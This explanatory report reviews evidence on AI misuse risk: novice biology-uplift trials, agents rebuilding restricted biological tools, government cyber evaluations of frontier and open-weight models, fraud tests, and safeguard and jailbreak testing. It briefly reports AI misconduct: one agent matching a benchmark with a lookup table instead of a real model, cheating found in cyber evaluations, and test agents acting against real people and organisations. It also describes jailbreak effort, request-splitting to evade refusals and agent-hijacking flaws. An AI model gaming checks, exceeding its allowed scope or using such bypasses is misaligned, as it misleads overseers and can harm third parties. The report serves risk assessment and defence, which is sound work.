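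On one test of practical virology knowledge, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, scored 22.2%. Beginners with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three problem sets that had an expert comparison. However, only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, which made up six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without AI, which reduces the effect of differences in ability between people, but the sample is still small.

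Participants with AI did no better on one long task. They scored 53% and those without it scored 58%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help because they gave both groups the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. But the result is hard to interpret, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If their explanation is right, much of the benefit elsewhere may have come from AI helping participants find the right information.

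### Beginners in the laboratory

Good written instructions may not be enough for a beginner, because laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people usually gain from practice and from watching others. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, distinguishes help with knowledge from help with these practical skills. People with no laboratory experience tried a common but complex task, some with AI and the internet and others with the internet alone.

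AISI has also studied beginners in the laboratory, but has published little about the results. The Trends Report states that beginners with access to a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who consulted it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and mentions no comparison group, so readers can't tell how many would have succeeded with a search engine. The link with heavier use is also weak evidence that the model helped, because careful or determined people may ask more questions and do better work.

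AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It also leaves out the names of the models and companies, because it meant the report to show general trends. These omissions make it harder for outsiders to check the findings or learn which products caused concern. AISI has said it hopes to publish more of its laboratory results. With success rates and group sizes, readers could judge much better how much the models helped, and AISI could publish these without revealing the task.

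The most detailed public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The trial recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. They spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled sensitive virology work. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to choose.

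The researchers assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had taken a four-hour course on using AI before being assigned to a group. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the staff who assessed the work did not know which group each person was in.

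Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). With a difference of only one person, the result does not establish whether AI helped, hindered or had no effect. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI greatly reducing people's chances or more than doubling them.

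Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around much higher success rates than they got, about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI. A separate group of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the low success rates, the researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large benefit from AI than against a moderate one.

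The AI group did better on several measures of partial progress:

- More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- On the task where AI seemed to help most, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of AI about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.
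- On the same task, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average.

The researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so it remained possible that AI slightly lowered the chance of success. The researchers chose this analysis after the main result came in, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

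Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on the design but gave them no authority over it. The trial's advance registration and blind assessment protect against bias better than the funders' assurances would.

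### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things, and their results are less contradictory than they first appear.

| Study | Participants | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's protocol study | Non-experts, number not given | Frontier models, not named | Write laboratory instructions | Odds of success 4.7 times as high with AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners in biology | Mostly leading models of mid-2025 | Solve problems on a computer | About 5% accuracy with the internet, 17% with AI |
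| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners in laboratory work | Leading models of mid-2025 | Do laboratory work for eight weeks | 6.6% finished with the internet, 5.2% with AI |

The difference between the last two studies is more likely due to the task than to the age of the models. A person can copy a good answer from a model into a written test, but has to carry out laboratory work by hand. The age of the models cannot explain much of the difference, because both studies gave participants OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

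The participants' opinions partly support this. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

But poor lab technique was not the only problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' lab notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked at one stage in which participants had to choose the right materials from a list, mainly by working on a computer, before doing the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them (about 21%) went on to succeed, which suggested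 that most had failed in the practical work.

Many of the 56, however, had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Others chose the right materials but the wrong method. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that only 29 people had made choices that could have worked. If 12 of these 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical stage was about 41%. The people who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab even with the right choices, so 41% may be too high for the group as a whole. Even so, some failures that looked like a lack of practical skill began with bad advice.

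This affects how long the trial's result is likely to hold. Practical skill might remain a barrier however good the models become, but developers can fix bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had held participants back, and that they answer badly written questions much better. The researchers expect future studies to find more uplift. Only a new trial could show how much more, because people may still ignore good advice or carry it out badly.

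People might also gain more from the same models if they learned to use them better or simply trusted them more. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although models can use photographs to diagnose problems. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a model working alone did better on many of the problems than a beginner using one. On one set of multiple-choice problems, the best model scored 49% alone, while beginners with AI scored 25%. But using AI more may not help. For the task they analysed, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded, although AISI did find a link in its own laboratory studies.

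The low success rates are also less reassuring for some kinds of attack than for others. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. The Active Site trial gives this argument some support, because more than half the internet group succeeded at one task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But the other core tasks proved much harder than expected. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and gave people separate tasks instead of one continuous project.

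In 2026, government bodies have published less about biology and chemistry than about hacking. AISI labelled two of its 2026 updates as chemical and biological work, both from 26 October. One is about rebuilding biological software and the other is about filtering training data. Neither measures how much a 2026 model helps a beginner in the laboratory. The Trends Report's findings are still useful as a record of progress, but the newest models it covers are more than a year old.

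Researchers also lack an agreed way to run and report uplift studies. On 24 November 2026, NIST announced a draft guide, SP 2400-801, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and invited comments until 22 February 2027. A common reporting standard would make results easier to compare, especially if it led researchers to publish each group's success rate alongside any odds ratio.

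### Can AI agents rebuild restricted biological tools?

Like chatbots, specialised biological AI tools could help with misuse. Scientists use these tools to predict the shapes of proteins or design new molecules. Some developers describe a tool in a paper but keep its code and trained model private. They may want to protect a product or, as AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains, to limit misuse. Keeping a tool private offers little protection if an outsider can use an AI agent to rebuild it from the paper.

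AISI and SecureBio tested this possibility in *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). They asked four coding agents, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, to build working versions of three published tools. They also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused. The agents had no internet access. They received training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the full paper describing the tool or only its abstract. Each agent attempted each tool three times with the full paper and three times with only the abstract, which made 72 attempts in all.

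The researchers scored each copy on one function of the original tool, with the original's own performance set at 100%. The results depended heavily on the tool:

- **A private tool for designing molecules.** All four agents matched it, with average scores between 99% and 102%.
- **ProteinMPNN, a public tool for designing protein sequences.** With the full paper, Claude Opus 5 averaged 110%, and the other agents averaged between 77% and 92%.
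- **RFdiffusion3, a public tool for generating protein structures.** No agent clearly succeeded.

An agent that scored above 100% had concentrated on the one measure being tested, while the original developers had wider aims, so its tool was not necessarily better than theirs.

On RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100%, an apparent match for the original, by building a table of known protein structures and returning entries from it instead of training a model to generate new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but its structures lacked a feature found in almost all of the original tool's output. The time limit may have been part of the problem, since the developers' own training code for RFdiffusion3 scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours.

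The average cost of an attempt ranged from about $13 for the molecule-design tool to $31 for RFdiffusion3. By comparison, Muthupandiyan and colleagues note that an earlier project to retrain AlphaFold2, a tool for predicting protein structures, took dozens of academics. But AlphaFold2 is a much larger undertaking than the two tools that the agents rebuilt successfully, and larger tools also need far more computing power to train.

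The agents may also have remembered parts of the public tools from training. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of the 24 attempts at the private tool. The results on the private tool are therefore better evidence that agents can work from a description. But that tool was the simplest of the three by the researchers' measure, so the result may not extend to more complex private tools.

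Keeping the code private may not be enough to prevent misuse, at least for simpler tools. Publishing less about the method may not help much either. For the private tool, agents did as well with the abstract as with the full paper. For ProteinMPNN, the full paper raised the average score only from 84.5% to 92.2%.

The data may be easier to protect. Muthupandiyan and colleagues supplied the training data for every tool, whereas someone trying to rebuild a restricted tool would first have to find suitable data. They suggest more research on controlling access to data to reduce misuse. A related approach is to leave sensitive data out when training an open-weight biological model. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found this effective, though further training may undo the effect.

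A rebuilt tool would still produce only designs on a computer. The researchers did not test whether the molecules worked. Anyone who wanted to use a design would have to make the molecule in a laboratory, and the evidence that AI helps beginners is weakest for laboratory work.

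## Can AI models carry out cyberattacks and help with fraud?

A cyberattack takes place on computers, so an AI agent can attempt all of it, whereas a biological attack requires someone to do physical work. This makes hacking easier to test than biology, because testers can build a practice target, direct an agent at it and record how far it gets.

By mid-2026, the best models could take over a small simulated company network without human help in more than half their attempts. But nobody was defending that network, and the published government tests do not show whether a model could take over a well-defended one. Open-weight models were several months behind. The institutes have published much less about fraud, but an AISI study from early 2026 found that the models of the time gave little practical help with complicated schemes.

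### Three ways to measure hacking ability

Most cyber tests are isolated challenges, usually of the capture-the-flag kind. Each challenge tests a particular skill, such as working out how a program operates without seeing its source code, or exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI has 96 of these tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, they fall into four levels, based on the experience a person would need:

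- technical non-expert, such as a data analyst who knows little about security
- apprentice, with roughly one to three years in cybersecurity
- practitioner, with three to ten years
- expert, with more than ten years

Success rates on isolated challenges give little idea of whether a model can work through a long problem, so AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time. Staff time a security expert on each challenge, or estimate how long one would take, then measure how the model's success rate varies with that time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes of expert work with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

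Cyber ranges are simulated networks, and of the tests used, they are the closest to a complete attack. An agent has to explore the network and break into one computer after another, using what it finds on each to reach the next. If it gets stuck early, it never reaches the later stages, so a model can do well on isolated challenges and still fail on a range.

### How fast models have improved

In late 2023, models succeeded on less than 9% of attempts at AISI's apprentice-level tasks. The best models' success rate was just over 10% in early 2024 and had reached 50% by December 2025, when AISI published its Trends Report.

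Progress on the hardest tasks came later and was faster. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It had up to 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times what AISI allowed on the easier tasks, which may explain part of the rise.

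A model's performance also depends on the software around it. For the Trends Report, AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and prompts of an agent built on a leading model, and the agent's success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best version of this software also needed about 13% as many tokens as an unimproved version to reach a 25% success rate. Attackers can make similar improvements, so the scores AISI gets with simpler software probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

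Time horizons have also grown faster than AISI first thought. In November 2025, it estimated that they were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. At the revised rate, time horizons become about 5.9 times as long in a year, compared with about 2.8 times at the earlier rate.

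Two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat even the faster trend. They did so well that AISI's tasks could no longer measure them properly. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

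The 4.7-month estimate has other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low, for the rest. The 4.7-month figure also comes from only a few models, though leaving out any one of them still gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Other researchers' results show similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from results on software tasks by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Lyptus Research, a safety research company, worked with ten security professionals and found that models' offensive cyber ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Because these results come from different tasks, AISI's trend is less likely to be an accident of the tasks it chose.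 But AISI and Lyptus both borrowed their method from METR, so all three could share its flaws. One flaw is that the time people need for a task is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for models, which struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly but can easily do others that people find hard.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its simulated company network has about 20 computers and servers in four connected sections. The attacker starts by surveying the network and ends with full control of it.

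Ranges were still very hard for models at the end of 2025. The Trends Report gives results for the first three stages of a nine-stage range. Models were getting better at the easiest of the three but had low success rates on the other two. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. A newer version that AISI received later completed it in six of ten, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten.

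By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, according to UK AISI and CAISI, and the two most reliable had completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts. The table gives results with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 |
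| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 3 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | Up to 7 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure success rates precisely. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so these results don't establish that the newer Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts, though some steps are much harder than others.

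AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The range has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it because the model got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary office computing, so the test revealed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts and was the first model to do so.

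An institute that tests an early version of a model may underestimate the version that customers eventually get. The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times on The Last Ones, up from three for the earlier version. That improvement alone could be chance, but together with the first success on Cooling Tower, it suggests that the model had improved, even though Anthropic had not renamed it.

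All these results are from the first half of 2026 or soon after, and developers have released stronger models since.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Developers cannot monitor or withdraw copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. Defenders therefore benefit when a closed model gains a hacking ability first, because they can use it to find and fix weaknesses before an open-weight model catches up.

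In July 2026, AISI estimated this gap at four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The new estimate comes mainly from GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 isolated challenges, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. AISI gives less weight to the range results because it has far fewer ranges than isolated challenges.

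The other open-weight model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on isolated challenges, which put it five months behind. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking even when new. It was therefore more than seven months behind on that range, a longer gap than AISI's headline estimate.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extra attempts would help if the model failed at random, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

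CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's. GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best closed models of the time, scoring 39% on CAISI's set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, against 66% for Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5.

The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patches that fixed them. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for partial progress. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

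The joint UK-US test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 also used ExploitBench. In that test, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, for any of the 41 flaws. Arbitrary code execution lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer, and the leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's score therefore came entirely from partial credit, and the overall scores understate how far it was from producing the most dangerous kind of exploit.

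Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It averaged 17 steps, slightly more than the 16 Opus 4.6 averaged in AISI's April report, and it completed the range once, which Opus 4.6 had not done. Opus 4.6 was about five months older, so this result fits AISI's estimate of the gap. UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary because the way they could access Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run.

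#### Why AISI and CAISI give different gaps

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models. This figure is not directly comparable with AISI's estimate of four to seven months, which covers only hacking. CAISI used its overall score, in which hacking counts for a fifth, alongside software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI's own results for GLM-5.2 show that how far a model appears to lag depends on the subject tested. In hacking, the model matched one released four months earlier. Overall, it was similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

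AISI's estimate depends mostly on GLM-5.2, while CAISI's estimate of eight months applies to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was weaker at hacking in both institutes' tests. To make its estimate, AISI looked for an older closed model with similar results, whereas CAISI used the statistical scale described earlier. AISI's estimate is more relevant to someone defending a computer network, but CAISI's is a better guide to how Chinese and American models compare in general.

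Neither figure is a forecast, and AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly as they had matched earlier progress.

#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 and published its weights two weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders and offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or altered the model once the weights were public. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said it had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after leading US models refused to help.

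In September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In their own tests at Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits of this kind, so an open-weight model gained a broadly similar, though not necessarily equal, ability in less than five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in portraying open-weight rivals as dangerous, so tests by other organisations carry more weight.

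Two evaluations support the finding that GLM-5.3 was a substantial advance. The security company Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

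### What the ranges leave out

A real company's network is usually harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Companies often have staff who watch for intruders and software that blocks or reports suspicious activity. The Last Ones also has a built-in route to the goal, while a real network might have no usable route. The agent starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first.

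The lack of alarms could greatly affect the results. An agent with 100 million tokens can keep trying approaches until one works. On a monitored network, its early failures might alert the defenders, who could then cut off its access. An average of 28.5 steps on The Last Ones is therefore a poor guide to how far the same model would get in a company with a good security team.

After first testing Mythos Preview, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not be sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI and CAISI later reached the same limited conclusion about Kimi K3. The finding still matters because attackers can look for the organisations with the weakest security. In response, AISI urged organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep detailed logs.

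Some features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. A criminal might also have better software for running the agent. But AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some recorded successes may not reflect real hacking skill.

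Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not be enough to measure its risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that evaluators also need to consider how attackers operate and how much damage an attack would do. For example, a model that is very good at a task criminals can already do cheaply might help them much less than one that is only moderately good at a slow and expensive part of many attacks.

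Critics of the concern over Mythos Preview point out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber tests, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes. This is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about what the models can do. The public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards that testers switched off when they measured its abilities, and criminals may take time to adopt a new tool.

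Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting software flaws. It was less clear how much the model had improved people's ability to find flaws in practice. Anthropic says that the organisations it gave early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but it is unclear from this figure how many they would have found with older models or other tools.

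ExploitBench uses real flaws in widely used software, but specifies which flaw the model should exploit. The Last Ones requires the agent to find its own way through a network, but that network contains weaknesses for it to find. Neither test shows whether a model can discover an unknown flaw in a real organisation's systems and exploit it without being caught.

AISI plans to narrow the gap with ranges that have active monitoring, security software on individual computers and a response to intrusions. Success on these ranges would be more meaningful, and they would help tell the best models apart now that several can complete The Last Ones. Some evidence has already come from outside simulations, although AISI had not intended this. In July 2026, agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations.

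### Fraud and other cybercrime

Testers use cyber ranges to measure what a model can do by itself. A fraudster is more likely to use a model as an assistant, for example to plan a scheme or write to a victim, so AISI developed a separate test for this kind of misuse.

Criminals have reportedly used language models to get remote jobs under false identities, gather information about victims and write convincing phishing messages, which trick people into revealing information or sending money. But police and media reports are a poor measure of how much the models helped. Fraudsters hide what they do, and AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* explains that reports don't always name the model or describe how well existing defences worked.

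Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with law enforcement and policy experts on three scenarios, which they describe in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026):

- romance scams, in which a fraudster pretends to be in love with the victim to get money
- CEO impersonation, in which a fraudster poses as a company's chief executive
- identity theft

The tests are "multi-turn", meaning each is a conversation with several requests instead of a single question. This suits complex fraud, which involves many stages, and a model might refuse to help with one stage but not another.

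Mai and colleagues found that models at the time gave minimal practical help with these crimes. Open-weight models helped considerably more after further training had removed their refusals, so safeguards partly explain why ordinary models helped so little. Models also gave more help when a user split a request into questions that each looked harmless than when the user stated a criminal purpose or tried a jailbreak. This is difficult for developers to prevent because honest users could ask many of the same questions.

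The researchers concluded that the current risk from text-generating models was relatively small. But their result applies to complex schemes, and a model could still save a criminal time on simple work such as translating or rewording messages. Saving even a little time on each message might matter to someone who sends thousands.

The study also covered only text. Someone impersonating a chief executive might use a cloned voice on the phone, which could be far more persuasive than an email. In February 2026, AISI began working with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, to study the security risks of voice systems. The fraud study dates from the same month, before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its framework is meant to be reused as models improve and criminals adapt.

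## How well do developers' safeguards stop misuse?

AISI and CAISI usually switch off at least some of a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. Ordinary customers get the model with its safeguards on, so how much they can misuse it also depends on how well those safeguards work.

By late 2025, AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, but the best-defended ones took an expert hours instead of minutes. Tests by outside groups in 2026 still found large differences between companies' safeguards. Open-weight models are much harder to protect.

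### What a safeguard test measures

In a capability test, evaluators try to get the model's best performance, while in a safeguard test they act as attackers and try to get help that the developer's rules forbid. Judging a model's risk requires both results, because a highly capable model can be dangerous even if its safeguards fail only occasionally.

One working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail. An unsuccessful search proves much less, because a more skilled or patient attacker might still find a way through. Testers therefore look at more than whether a bypass exists:

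- how much expert time it takes to find
- how many kinds of harmful request it works on
- how quickly the developer fixes it

Testers also check the quality of the answers, since a jailbreak that produces nonsense is of little use. The universal jailbreaks that AISI found gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

How much safeguards hinder honest users also matters. A developer could prevent a lot of misuse by blocking every question about biology, but the model would then be useless to biologists.

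### Ten minutes and seven hours

The Trends Report compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. AISI found a universal jailbreak for each that worked on requests about biological misuse, one of the subjects developers defend most heavily. Breaking the first system's safeguards took an expert 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. AISI estimates that this was about 40 times the effort, although the two attacks worked about equally well once found.

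AISI does not name the systems, and it gives them as an example of progress. They are not an industry average.

The times are also weak evidence about less skilled attackers. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it gives no measurements for novices. The seven hours cover only inventing the jailbreak. If an expert published it, a novice might be able to copy it until the developer blocked it. The 10-minute result is more worrying because the weakness was public and a novice could have looked it up.

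Expert time may also become a less useful measure if attackers automate the search, as AISI did with its technique of February 2026.

AISI's comparison measures how often the model complied. AISI warns that this does not show whether the information was correct or whether a novice could understand it.

### Why some models are better defended than others

In AISI's latest tests for the Trends Report, basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some new systems, while others resisted specialists for many hours. AISI attributes the difference mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences and which products they protect most strongly.

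AISI often found it much easier to get forbidden help on subjects other than biological misuse. Some filters cover only one subject, and developers can block a subject more strictly if few people have an honest reason to ask about it. Hacking is hard to block strictly because people who defend networks need much of the same help as people who attack them. Safeguards also varied within a subject, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

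AISI found little sign that more capable models are more resistant to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can be easier to exploit if its developer relies on a weaker model to monitor it. The competition covered a range of harmful requests, so the relationship might be different for biological misuse alone.

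FAR.AI, a private safety research organisation, has published more recent results. It estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300.

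The security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition with AISI, measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the rate for requests about biological weapons is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If each attempt independently had a 2.9% chance of success, a persistent attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, though, and the developer might ban the account first.

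Gray Swan's November 2026 competition gives some idea of how often ordinary attackers succeed. About 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and roughly a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on the best-defended model to 11.4% on the weakest. Some of those who never succeeded may have made only a few attempts, and anyone who did succeed could help many others by sharing the method.

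### How the institutes help developers fix weaknesses

UK AISI also uses its tests to help companies improve their safeguards. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help leading developers strengthen their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of this work in September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests that began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype of the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the products' engineering and settings, corrected how it enforced its policies, and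 retrained some of the classifiers that detect forbidden content.

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate its user on other websites. The user would have been the victim rather than the person misusing the model. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

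Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that look for attempts to misuse its models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company individually patched some of the weaknesses the institutes found. After one universal jailbreak, it instead restructured its safeguards to address the underlying type of weakness. This is slower than patching but can also stop related attacks that nobody has tried yet.

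The testers had advantages that real attackers lack. AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI said that by the end of the work, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that the company would probably have caught and eventually banned a real attacker. An institute can therefore find a jailbreak that few outsiders could, but real attackers can outnumber a small government team and have no deadline.

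Most of the detail about these fixes comes from the companies, which benefit from showing that they solved the problems. The institutes partly support their accounts. OpenAI reports that AISI thinks the company's safeguards became substantially stronger, and NIST credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". Neither institute's announcement includes before-and-after measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was.

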